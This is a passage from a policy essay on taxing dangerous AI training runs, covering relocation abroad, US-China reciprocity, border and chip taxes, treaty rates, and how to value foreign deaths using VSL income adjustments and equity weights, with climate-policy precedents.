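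The rule also gives no reason to prevent a disaster that would kill only foreigners, because any multiple of a zero domestic charge is zero. A self-interested country might still agree to prevent such disasters if other countries agreed in return to prevent attacks on its own residents.

### How much AI development would move abroad

A company can train a model far from its customers, so a tax on training may be easier to escape than a tax on a power plant. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may move their computing to the countries with the lowest taxes. OpenAI has made a similar argument about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the belief that safety rules would make a country lose the AI race, quotes the company's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI also told a British consultation that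 companies make strategic decisions about where to train models.

However, a company has an interest in exaggerating how easily it could leave. Frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing tokens, describes those chips and most of the companies that develop frontier models as highly concentrated in a handful of rich countries. A developer would therefore have few places to go at first, though it could build its next data center abroad.

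L also depends on the size of the charge. At $14 million per death, a run that added a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would owe about $4.6 million for its 0.33 expected American deaths. Few companies would move a major project to avoid that charge. A run a thousand times as dangerous would owe $4.6 billion, and many companies might move to avoid that. L would therefore probably be highest for the runs that a government most wanted to stop.

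Small countries could attract AI developers. A country of ten million people would charge very little if it counted only its own deaths, and it would receive all the local tax revenue from a new data center.

The rule so far treats relocated work as equally dangerous. If it is k times as dangerous as the work it replaces, the multiplier becomes 1 − kL + R. If half the activity moves (L = 0.5), there is no reciprocity (R = 0) and k is 3, the multiplier is −0.5. The tax would then raise the risk to the country that imposed it, and a self-interested government would do better to pay developers to stay.

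Work that moved to China would not necessarily be more dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says the idea that Chinese AI is a "wild west" is largely a myth. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, reports that Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release and that China's frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The US federal framework for testing before release is voluntary. The greater danger may be that a company willing to move to avoid a safety tax would choose a country with weak oversight.

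### Whether rivals would slow down too

When one competitor in a race slows down, the others may slow down too because they have less to fear, which makes R positive. But a rival may instead speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead, which makes R negative. If a Chinese laboratory added one extra run for every five American runs cancelled, R would be −0.2 and the self-interested charge would be 80 percent of the domestic one, even with no leakage.

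The United States and China began to coordinate on AI in 2026, though mainly by sharing information. In September, the United States proposed a system of incident alerts but kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later, the two countries agreed to set up such a channel at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

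In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But in September, President Trump had said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

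Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement after the meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

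None of this shows that China would cancel a training run because the United States had cancelled one. For now, an American government should probably assume an R close to zero when it sets a charge on its own. The new contacts could raise R later, since countries are more likely to cooperate if they understand what the others are doing. But an alert about an accident doesn't reveal how much training a country is doing, and a government would need to know that to detect cheating on a limit or a tax.

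A race also weakens the incentive to keep cooperating. Leigh warns that superintelligence could give one government such an overwhelming advantage that ordinary international negotiation would stop working. A country that expected this would worry less about retaliation in later rounds. Suppose it would normally give the next round 95 percent of the weight of the present one, but sees only an even chance that the next round will matter. The weight then falls to 47.5 percent, below the 60 percent needed for cooperation in the two-country example.

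### A border charge, a tax on chips or a treaty rate

A border charge would make foreign developers pay the same tax as domestic ones when they sell in the home market. If a company moved a training run abroad to avoid a $10 million tax, it would owe the $10 million when it offered the model to American customers. The move would avoid the tax only if the company gave up those customers.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a levy on AI value recognized in the customer's country and finds that the revenue doesn't depend on where the servers are. This suggests that a catastrophe charge could work even when the servers are abroad. Companies can still avoid the levy by booking their profits elsewhere, so it needs rules against avoidance. A catastrophe charge would also need reliable information about how the company had trained its AI model, which a foreign government might refuse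 to provide.

A border charge might increase reciprocity as well as reduce leakage. If foreign developers will have to pay the tax anyway, their own government may prefer to collect it first. The Niskanen Center describes a similar incentive for carbon, where countries with carbon prices are better placed when their exports face border charges. But a border charge would miss a model that a company used only internally or that a foreign army kept secret. It would also be hard to collect on a model that anyone could download for free.

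A tax on advanced chips would be harder to avoid by moving a data center, provided the government collected it when the manufacturer sold the chip. Chips are also easier to track than software because they are concentrated in a few countries. But the government would have to set the tax before anyone knew how the buyer would use the chip. A hospital analyzing scans would pay as much per chip as a company training a dangerous model, unless the government gave refunds for safer uses. The tax would also miss chips that companies already owned, and a high rate would encourage other countries to make their own chips. China might see the tax as another export restriction, which could lower R.

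A treaty rate would deal with leakage most directly, since a developer would gain nothing by moving between member countries. It would also make reciprocity part of the agreement. The GCSP article describes a rough consensus around computing thresholds of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs for identifying the most powerful models, and the same measure could help define what the treaty taxed. Countries would still have to agree on a rate and find ways to verify each other's training. They might also need a border charge against countries that stayed out.

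The treaty might not need many members at first. If the United States and China agreed to count each other's deaths, each would charge for 1.73 billion deaths in the case of extinction, assuming a Chinese population of 1.4 billion. If all deaths were valued equally, the rate would be 5.2 times the US domestic rate but only 1.2 times the Chinese one, so the United States would probably want a lower rate or something in return. Such a treaty could cover much of the world's frontier development, but its rate would leave out the deaths of about 6.3 billion people in other countries.

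## What a foreign death is worth in money

If the United States and China agreed to count each other's deaths, they would still have to decide how many dollars a Chinese death adds to the charge. A treaty rate of 5.2 times the US domestic rate is based on valuing every death equally. Economists who compare deaths across countries usually take the value of a statistical life (VSL) from a rich country and lower it for countries where people earn less.

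### Carrying a VSL from one country to another

Few poor countries have reliable VSL studies of their own, so analysts borrow a figure from elsewhere and adjust it for income. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, set out the standard formula. In the notation of the AI charge, with y for average income per person, it is

v_1 = v_h × (y_1 ÷ y_h)^e

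The exponent e is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. Suppose that the US VSL is $10 million and that people in another country earn a tenth of what Americans earn. The value of a death there is then

- $10 million × 0.1^0.5, or about $3.2 million, if the elasticity is 0.5
- $10 million × 0.1, or $1 million, if the elasticity is 1
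- $10 million × 0.1^1.5, or about $0.32 million, if the elasticity is 1.5.

An elasticity of zero would leave the value at $10 million, which is uniform valuation at the US figure.

At an elasticity of 1, people everywhere would give up the same share of their income for the same cut in risk. Above 1, poorer people would give up a smaller share, which is plausible because they must first pay for food and rent. Robinson and colleagues calculate that the average American would pay nearly $1,000, or about 1.7 percent of average income, to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. In the poorest countries, $1,000 is most or all of a year's income, so people there could not pay that much.

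### Evidence on the elasticity

Robinson and colleagues looked for studies from the 172 countries that the World Bank had classed as low- or middle-income at any time between 1997 and 2017. Only 26 studies met their criteria, from 15 countries, none of which was still classed as low-income. In 17 of the studies, researchers asked people what they would pay for a lower risk, and in the other nine they compared wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. Robinson and colleagues then calculated the elasticity that would turn the US figure into each local estimate. The elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5.

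That mean depends heavily on which estimates Robinson and colleagues kept. They dropped 12 of the 27 because the VSL was implausibly high or low relative to national income. The upper limit was roughly the US ratio, about 160 times average income. Any poorer country with a lower ratio than the US must have an elasticity above 1, so the limit guaranteed that every remaining estimate would be above 1. The finding that the elasticity exceeds 1 is therefore partly an assumption, though it may well be right to exclude a study in which poor people appear to spend a larger share of their income on safety than Americans do. Across the remaining studies, they found no clear relationship between income and the VSL.

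They recommend that analysts try three calculations. The first starts from the US ratio and uses an elasticity of 1.5, but never values a death at less than 20 times average income. For a country with an average income of $5,000, it gives $240,000. The other two use an elasticity of 1. For the same country, starting from the US ratio gives $800,000, and starting from a lower ratio of 100 times income, which comes from surveys in many countries, gives $500,000.

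Other researchers have found lower elasticities. Viscusi and Masterman (2017) combined wage studies from around the world and corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to reject results outside an expected range. According to Robinson and colleagues, Viscusi and Masterman recommended an elasticity of 1.0 because it is easy to work with and none of their models ruled it out. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, did a similar analysis of surveys. Their average was close to 1 but fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 when they allowed for other differences among the studies. They found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

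*Potential VSL adjustment factors*, part of new guidance from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses a much larger dataset of 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its simplest model gives an income elasticity of 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. For a country with a tenth of US income, that interval implies values from about $2.1 million down to $0.28 million per death. Estimates for only low- and middle-income countries give elasticities from 1.16 to 2.14.

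The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends an elasticity of 1 and advises testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for the rest. In Tanzania, the value of a death is about $240,000 at an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 at 1.5. In Luxembourg, it is $19.2 million at 1, 80 times the Tanzanian figure, and $12.1 million at 0.5.

An elasticity of 1 seems a sensible central figure for an AI charge, and 1.5 is a serious possibility for the poorest countries. An elasticity of 0.5 fits comparisons among rich countries but has little support for comparing the United States with Tanzania. All of these figures are extrapolations for the poorest countries, where researchers have done almost no studies.

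### Exchange rates and purchasing power

The formula also needs foreign income in dollars, which is commonly converted using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity. Purchasing power parity adjusts for the fact that a haircut or a meal costs less in a poor country. It expresses income in international dollars, each of which buys about as much locally as a US dollar buys in the United States.

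Robinson and colleagues report that average income in India in 2015 was $6,060 by purchasing power but $1,600 by exchange rates. In Malawi, the figures were $1,120 and $340. The table applies the formula to these incomes, using a US VSL of $10 million and a US income of $57,900 for the purchasing-power estimates and $55,980 for the exchange-rate estimates.

| Country and measure of income | Share of US income | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
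|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, purchasing power | 10.5% | $3.2 million | $1.0 million | $340,000 |
| India, exchange rates | 2.9% | $1.7 million | $290,000 | $48,000 |
| Malawi, purchasing power | 1.9% | $1.4 million | $190,000 | $27,000 |
| Malawi, exchange rates | 0.6% | $780,000 | $61,000 | $4,700 |

Some of the gap comes from the units, because the purchasing power rows are in international dollars and the exchange rate rows are in ordinary US dollars. At an elasticity of 1, both methods give almost the same number of rupees for an Indian death, because both multiply Indian income by the American ratio of VSL to income. They differ only in how they convert those rupees to dollars. At other elasticities the number of rupees differs too, and at 1.5 the purchasing power method gives nearly twice as many.

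A legislature therefore has to specify whether an international dollar of harm adds a full US dollar to the tax. Purchasing power seems the better measure if the developer pays the US Treasury and no money goes to India, because the tax is meant to reflect how much the victims stand to lose, and 100 rupees buys more in India than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States. If the government used the revenue to compensate people in India, exchange rates would matter too, because each dollar it sent would buy almost four times as much there as at home.

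### The 1995 dispute over the climate panel's report

Governments disputed these choices in 1995, when the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was preparing its second assessment. A team of economists that included David Pearce of University College London had drafted a chapter on the social costs of climate change. They valued a death in the richest countries at $1.5 million and one in poorer developing countries at $100,000. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that they based these values on what communities were willing and able to pay to avoid the risk of death.

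The people who wrote the draft knew this would cause trouble. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) quotes their admission that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off". They put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so critics feared that governments would use the chapter to justify doing nothing.

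India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, objected to the method in March, before the first conference of the countries that had signed the UN climate treaty. In a letter to other ministers, reproduced in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995), he called it "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the value of a life should depend on the victim's income. He added that developing countries had not caused the problem, and that converting their losses at exchange rates made the damage look smaller than it was.

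The economists and the delegates met in Geneva at the end of July. According to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors. Delegates vetoed the summary for policymakers and asked for a common value of life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

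His defense was partly about method. He told Times Higher Education that the report simply recorded that people value risks differently and that income affects those values. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He also said that averaging the values would hardly change the overall conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for using the higher value for everyone.

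Using the same value for every death changes the total only if that value differs from the average for the people who die. Suppose that climate change kills nine people in a poor country and one in a rich country. The draft values each death in the poor country at $100,000 and the one in the rich country at $1.5 million, for a total of $2.4 million. The average is $240,000, and valuing all ten deaths at that figure gives the same total. Valuing them all at $1.5 million gives $15 million, about six times as much. The delegates who wanted the higher figure were therefore asking for a much larger estimate of damage, while those who would have settled for an average might have established the principle of equal value but barely changed the total.

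The critics also produced their own numbers. In *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, written for the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, Meyer and Cooper (1995) valued every life at $1.5 million and put the damage by 2050 at 12 to 130 percent of world output. Equal values explain only part of the increase, because Meyer and Cooper also added deaths from malaria and malnutrition, allowed for more warming, and valued other losses in poor countries, such as wetlands, at rich-country rates. Their paper doesn't show how much of the increase comes from valuing lives equally.

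IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, but in Geneva the delegates rejected the summary and the economists would not change the chapter. The full assessment came out in 1996. In *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997) returned to the charge that it is unethical to value the same risk differently in different countries.

In its next assessment, in 2001, the panel was more sympathetic to using the same value for every country. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* reports that many analysts find unequal values unacceptable when the international community decides the policy. They use an average VSL instead, which one group of researchers had put at about 1 million euros. The panel concedes that this is not what individuals would pay, but describes it as a value adjusted for equity, equivalent to giving more weight to poorer people's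 losses.

Later economists have accepted some of the critics' other complaints. Aubrey Meyer had objected that the draft assumed poor countries would stay poor, although other IPCC work assumed they would grow richer and so be willing to pay more for safety. The OECD now recommends raising the VSL in line with economic growth. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) does the same in an interim method for World Health Organization members. It measures income by purchasing power, as Nath had wanted, and projects that the global average VSL will rise from 3.76 million international dollars in 2024 to 9.77 million in 2100. Growth would matter less for a charge on an AI catastrophe expected within a few years. The critics have mostly lost the argument for equal values, though, since the OECD still uses a different value for each country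 by default.

### How EPA valued deaths abroad in 2023

EPA's 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon valued deaths in each country in proportion to its income per person (an elasticity of 1). With EPA's central US value of $10.7 million, a death in a country with a tenth of US income per person counts as $1.07 million. The OECD describes this as the most common approach in studies of climate damage.

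EPA therefore counted foreign deaths without valuing them equally. If an AI statute required an agency to include deaths worldwide but didn't specify the value of each death, the agency would probably copy EPA's method.

EPA does not adjust the VSL for differences in income between Americans, although if values should follow what people would pay, there is as much reason to adjust between two American counties as between two countries. One possible defense is that Americans share a government and have agreed to treat each other as equals when it makes rules. The OECD suggests a similar argument for the European Union, where a single VSL may suit common policies because each country typically has one vote. By that reasoning, countries that joined a treaty on AI risk could reasonably adopt one value for all their residents, even if they used lower values for people in other countries.

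### Whether the case for lower values survives when a developer pays

The case for income-adjusted values is strongest when people pay for their own safety. Suppose the average income in a country is $1,000, and its government could remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from everyone at a cost of $500 per person, or $5 million for each death prevented. If every country used a rich country's VSL of $10 million, the program's benefits would exceed its costs. But it would take half of the average income, and most people would rather spend that money on food, school or treatment for more common illnesses.

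David Pearce warned that if everyone had the same value, we "would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving." For a poor country using a rich country's VSL, this is only a slight exaggeration. At $10 million per death, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of death would be worth $10,000 per person, or ten years' income in the example above.

An American tax on AI developers works differently, because the people at risk don't buy the safety. Ignoring deaths elsewhere, suppose that canceling a training run would cost an American developer $5 million and prevent one expected death in a country with a tenth of US income. Together, the people there would pay $1 million to avoid the risk. The developer would pay an income-adjusted charge of $1 million and go ahead, but it would cancel the run if the charge were a uniform $10 million.

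Canceling the run costs the residents nothing and spares them a risk that they would pay $1 million to avoid. Allowing it gives them no extra money for food or schools, because the developer keeps its profit and the US Treasury keeps the tax. The argument against forcing poor people to buy expensive safety therefore fails here, though the residents would be right to refuse if they had to pay the $5 million themselves.

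An economist could still defend the lower charge as efficient. The run is worth $5 million to the developer, while avoiding the risk is worth only $1 million to the residents. If the developer paid them $2 million to accept the risk, both sides would be better off than if it canceled the run. This is a good argument for allowing the run if the residents are paid, but a much weaker one if they aren't, and they receive nothing from a tax paid to the US Treasury.

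The case for lower values is stronger if people in poor countries bear part of the cost. A developer might pass the tax on to customers in India, or cancel a model that would have provided them with cheap services. Indians would then give up money or services for safety at a rate based on American incomes. A government could account for the lost services by subtracting from the tax the benefits foreigners would get from the model beyond what they pay for it. Higher prices are harder to correct for, but most of the burden would probably still fall on people in richer countries, who buy more AI services and own more of the companies.

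Meyer and Cooper argue, more technically, that economists should measure damage by the compensation victims would accept, not by their willingness to pay. Robinson and colleagues prefer willingness to pay because, they say, most policies spend money on improvements instead of compensating people for damage. A tax on endangering people seems closer to compensation.

However, this change might not make the values equal. Meyer and Cooper expect much higher figures because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. But income hardly limits what people can pay to avoid the risk from a single training run. At a VSL of $14 million, a one-in-a-billion risk is worth 1.4 cents per person, which almost anyone could pay. For other reasons, people may still demand more than they would pay, and Robinson and colleagues write that economists don't understand the gap well. But $100 is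 worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a poor person might accept less.

### The case for equal values and the choice of a common figure

Uniform valuation therefore needs the moral premise that someone who endangers others should not pay less because the people at risk are poor. Nath, like Meyer and Cooper, appealed to responsibility as well as equality. Meyer and Cooper thought it appropriate to charge for the damage at rich-country rates because the rich countries had caused most of it. The same reasoning applies to a training run in California that endangers people in Malawi.

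Unequal values can also give developers a bad incentive. Suppose a laboratory has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people nearby, which is one expected death. If the US government taxed its companies' laboratories wherever they were, the charge would be $10 million in the United States but $1 million in a country with a tenth of US income. A company could save $9 million by moving the laboratory, and the danger, to the poorer country. Moving would not reduce the charge for extinction risk, because everyone would die wherever the laboratory was.

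The main difficulty with uniform valuation is choosing the common figure. The US VSL is high largely because Americans are rich, so it wouldn't measure anything about Malawians if it were applied to them. Valuing everyone equally is just as consistent with using a world average. The OECD puts that average at $2.7 million when each person has equal weight, compared with $8.5 million for the United States. Using the US figure would make the global charge for extinction about three times as large as using the average.

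A world average would put the US government in the awkward position of valuing an American death at $2.7 million in its AI tax and at about $14 million in a road safety rule. It would also do little for people in poor countries. If everyone dies, the average times the number of people equals the sum of the income-adjusted values, as in the 1995 example, so the developer would pay the same tax and take the same risks. The average would raise the charge only for disasters that killed mostly poor people, and would lower it for those that killed mostly rich people.

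The United States has a better reason to use its own VSL for foreign deaths when it taxes its own companies, which is that a developer would then pay as much for endangering a Malawian as for endangering an American. This rule is about how companies should treat people, and it doesn't assume that Malawians would pay $14 million to prevent an expected death. It gives Malawi no reason to use the same figure in its own road safety program.

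### What the taxing country would pay

Rowell and Wexler recommend that a country by default value foreign lives at what its own people would pay to protect them, which leads to another kind of figure. Rowell explains that they first looked at regulation, torts and the laws of war, because officials in these fields already weigh foreign lives against domestic resources and might have developed their own principles.

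Under this default, the money value of a foreign death depends on how much people in the taxing country earn and how much they care about the death. The victim's income matters only if it affects how much they care. If each of 330 million Americans would pay one cent to prevent one expected death in Malawi, that death is worth $3.3 million to the United States, far more than the Malawian figures in the table at an elasticity of 1. At five cents each, it would be worth $16.5 million, more than the VSL that US agencies use for an American. Americans presumably care about each other too, so a fair comparison would add that concern to the American figure.

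The default suits aid or rescue better than a tax on dangerous training runs. In such a tax, it lets the people of the country creating the danger decide what the victims' lives are worth. It also makes that value depend on how many people live there. If people in a country of ten million cared just as much and would also pay one cent each, the same Malawian death would add only $100,000 to their country's tax.

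## Weighting losses by the victim's income

Equity weights can give every death the same value while basing that value on what victims would pay for safety. An economist first values each death at the VSL for the victim's income, which gives a death in a poor country a low value. The economist then multiplies each loss by a weight that is larger for poorer people. Under certain assumptions, the weights exactly offset the differences in VSL.

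The premise is that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. After losing $100, a farmer in Malawi might have to give up several weeks' food, while an American software engineer might have to give up one dinner out. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats these losses as equal.

### The formula

The equity weight on a loss is

weight = (reference income ÷ victim's income)^η

The reference income is the income at which the weight equals one. The power η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and all the weights are one. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone earning $50,000 as to someone earning $100,000. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) put typical values between 1 and 2. At 1.4, the value OMB suggested in 2023, a person with half the reference income gets a weight of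 2.6 and a person with a tenth of it gets a weight of 25.

This power, η, measures how much less each dollar matters to people as they get richer, whereas e, the income elasticity of the VSL, measures how much more they pay for safety. Economists estimate η from evidence such as how people handle financial risk and how satisfied they say they are at different incomes. *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon*, a Yale senior essay (Shimberg 2023), reports that OMB's evidence included risk studies with values from 0.7 to 1.8 and well-being studies with values from 1.2 to 1.39. OMB also used estimates of e as evidence about η.

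The choice of η is partly ethical, because a government may dislike inequality more or less than these studies imply. In *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007) consider inferring η from a country's tax code or foreign aid, but point out that a tax code may itself be unfair. They conclude that it is almost impossible to choose a value without discussing ethics.

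### How the weight cancels the income adjustment

In the notation of the AI charge, the weighted value of a death in country 1 is

v_h × (y_1 ÷ y_h)^e × (y_ref ÷ y_1)^η

where y_ref is the reference income. If e and η are both 1, the victim's income y_1 cancels and the value becomes

v_h × (y_ref ÷ y_h)

This is the VSL at the reference income, and it is the same for every victim. People in a poor country would pay fewer dollars for safety, but each dollar matters more to them by the same factor.

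The reference income then determines the common value. The OECD's figures are $8.5 million for an American death and $2.7 million for the world average. In a country with a tenth of US income, the income-adjusted value is $850,000.

- If US income is the reference, the weight for that country is 10 and the death counts as $8.5 million. An American death has a weight of 1 and also counts as $8.5 million.
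- If world average income is the reference, the weight for that country is about 3.2 and the death counts as $2.7 million. An American death has a weight of about 0.32 and also counts as $2.7 million.

Like uniform valuation, weighting therefore leads to either the US VSL or the world average. Anthoff and Tol (2008), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, note that the victim's income cancels out whenever e and η are equal, even if neither is 1, but that they are equal only in exceptional circumstances.

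### When the two numbers differ

The table shows the value of a death in a country with a tenth of US income, using a US VSL of $10 million and US income as the reference.

| Power in the weight (η) | VSL elasticity 0.5 | VSL elasticity 1 | VSL elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $3.2 million | $1 million | $320,000 |
| 1 | $32 million | $10 million | $3.2 million |
| 1.4 | $79 million | $25 million | $7.9 million |
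| 2 | $316 million | $100 million | $32 million |

If η is smaller than the elasticity, the weight only partly reverses the income adjustment, so poor people's deaths still count for less than American deaths. They count for more if η is larger. With OMB's 1.4 and an elasticity of 1, the death in the table counts as 2.5 American deaths. A death in Malawi, where income is 1.9 percent of the US level by purchasing power, would count as almost five.

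Few people who want equal treatment would ask for one Malawian death to count as five American deaths, and the result probably comes from combining inconsistent estimates. In the simplest model of the VSL, a person's VSL is the well-being they would lose by dying, divided by the well-being they get from an extra dollar. Multiplying the VSL by an equity weight undoes that division, leaving the well-being lost by dying. In this model, a Malawian death could count as five American deaths only if a Malawian lost five times as much well-being by dying. A legislature that wants equal values should therefore set η equal to the elasticity, or write one VSL into the law.

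### Whose income should be the reference

Anthoff and colleagues show how much the reference income can matter. In one of their scenarios, a tonne of carbon does $269 of weighted damage with US income as the reference, $50 with world average income and $3.40 with income in sub-Saharan Africa, although the physical damage and the victims are the same in all three cases. These figures are for a tonne of carbon, which produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and they give future well-being the same weight as present well-being.

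Changing the reference income, like changing the currency, has no effect on a decision if the analyst weights costs and benefits in the same way.

- With US income as the reference, the cost counts as $100 and the damage as $269, so the cut is worthwhile.
- With world average income as the reference, the cost to the American counts as only $19 and the damage as $50, so the cut is still worthwhile.
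- If the analyst compares the $50 with an unweighted cost of $100, the cut wrongly appears to be a waste.

The mistake in the last case is easy to make with a tax, because a developer compares the rate with ordinary dollars of its own profit. A US tax based on world average income would measure the harm in units worth more than the ordinary dollars it charges. Anthoff and colleagues therefore recommend using the income of the region that does the analysis as the reference. Shimberg, following the economist William Nordhaus, similarly recommends the income of the people who bear the cost.

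For an American AI tax, both rules use US income, so every death would be valued at the US VSL if e and η are equal. Taken literally, the rule about who bears the cost could lead to an even higher charge. If the tax fell mainly on shareholders with twice the average American income and η were 1, every death, including American deaths, would be valued at twice the US VSL.

### National governments and weights meant for the world

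Anthoff and Tol object to national governments using weights based on world average income. Such weights suit an imaginary planner who governs the whole world, but the British government and the European Commission used them for their own climate decisions. As a result, both valued climate damage in Europe at less than Europeans would, and valued health damage less when it came from climate change than when it came from air pollution.

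Anthoff and Tol propose four alternatives, all of which value harm at home at the home country's own values. They differ in how they treat harm abroad. Applied to an AI tax, and assuming that e and η are both 1, they give these values for a death in a country with a tenth of US income, if the US VSL is $10 million:

- **Sovereignty.** The government ignores harm abroad, so the death adds nothing. This is the domestic charge.
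- **Altruism.** The government gives foreigners' well-being some fraction of the weight it gives its own residents' well-being. At one-eighth, the death adds $1.25 million.
- **Good neighbor.** The government counts the well-being that its country's actions take from foreigners as fully as its own residents' well-being. The death adds $10 million.
- **Compensation.** The government has to pay the victims for the damage at their own values. The death adds $1 million.

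Compensation needs no equity weight because a dollar sent to the victims already does more good than a dollar kept in the United States. If the US Treasury keeps the tax revenue, the government is in the good neighbor's position, and the higher, equity-weighted value is appropriate.

The good neighbor's rule gives much lower values when a poor country applies it. If Malawi taxed its own AI developers this way, it would value every death, including American deaths, at the Malawian VSL of about $190,000. This is consistent, because each dollar of tax is a much larger sacrifice for a Malawian, but it also means a developer could cut its tax by moving there.

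In a summary of the published version, Anthoff and Tol (2010) report that the highest carbon tax these positions support is up to 70 times the lowest, and that the difference comes entirely from ethical views about what countries owe each other.

### Three different effects on carbon values

Shimberg's preferred social cost of carbon is $380 a tonne, twice EPA's $190. It values every death at the world average VSL but does not use equity weights, so it leaves other losses, such as damaged crops, unweighted. Shimberg also used a different estimate of where heat kills people, which raised the figure to $231 before the change in the VSL. Replacing income-adjusted values with a single VSL raised it by a further 65 percent.

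With equity weights on all losses and an η of 1.24, the figure rises to $504 if the reference is world average income and $2,466 if it is US income. Shimberg also tested the cancellation result and found that, with η and the elasticity both at 1 and a fixed path for income and emissions, the damage from deaths was exactly the same with equity weights as with a world average VSL.

A single VSL can also lower the total. Shimberg also ran the calculation with the GIVE model's standard estimate of heat deaths, which puts more of them in richer countries. With that estimate, moving to the world average VSL cut mortality damage from $87 to $77 a tonne.

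Prest and colleagues find a larger effect from weights than Shimberg finds from a single VSL. With OMB's η of 1.4 and US median income as the reference, weights increase the social cost of carbon almost eightfold. The effect is large because more than 90 percent of the world's people earn less than the median American, so their losses get weights above one. An η between 1 and 1.5 gives a roughly fourfold to tenfold increase, and an η of 2 gives a more than 25-fold increase.

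In carbon estimates, η also affects the discount rate, since people in the future will probably be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Raising η therefore gives less weight to future damage and more to damage in poor countries. Prest and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing weighted and unweighted figures with the same discounting. For an AI catastrophe a few years away, the effect on discounting would be small.

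| Estimate | Equity weights | Reference income | Dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimberg, income-adjusted VSL | None | None | $231 |
| Shimberg, world average VSL | None | None | $380 |
| Shimberg | η = 1.24 | World average | $504 |
| Shimberg | η = 1.24 | United States | $2,466 |
| Prest and colleagues, income-adjusted VSL | None | None | $185 |
| Prest and colleagues | η = 1.4 | United States | $400 to more than $1,300, depending on how much they discount future well-being |

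Lang (2026) finds a much smaller effect in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*. Lang calculates the carbon price that would be best for the world if every country had to charge the same price and no money moved between countries. Counting everyone's well-being equally makes the 2025 price about 15 percent higher than the standard method does, because the standard method ignores differences in what a dollar is worth to rich and poor people.

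The effect is small because poor countries also pay Lang's carbon price, so giving more weight to their losses raises both the value of preventing climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Prest and colleagues instead measure damage to the whole world in dollars that Americans would pay. In Lang's model, taking account of inequality raises the shared price only if poorer countries would choose a higher price than richer ones. The price rises because of Africa, which has the highest damage from an extra tonne and the fastest population growth, and would choose more than twice the US price.

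Lang finds that if countries can charge different prices, rich countries should charge more and poor countries less, and total emissions would be 21 percent lower than under the standard method.

A US tax on American AI developers is closer to the case that Prest and colleagues study, because people in rich countries would bear most of the cost and most of the victims would be elsewhere. A treaty rate applied in every country would be closer to Lang's case. But poor countries do little frontier training, so they would bear less of the cost than they do for carbon, and weighting might raise a treaty rate by more than 15 percent.

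### Official practice

The US Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon considered equity weights when it set the first government-wide carbon figures. In its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the group accepted that a given loss may do more harm in a poor country but judged weights inappropriate for domestic regulation. It thought the right weight would be hard to determine, and noted that a full account would also have to weight the costs of cutting emissions. The group counted harm to foreigners but weighted each dollar of it the same as a dollar of harm to Americans.

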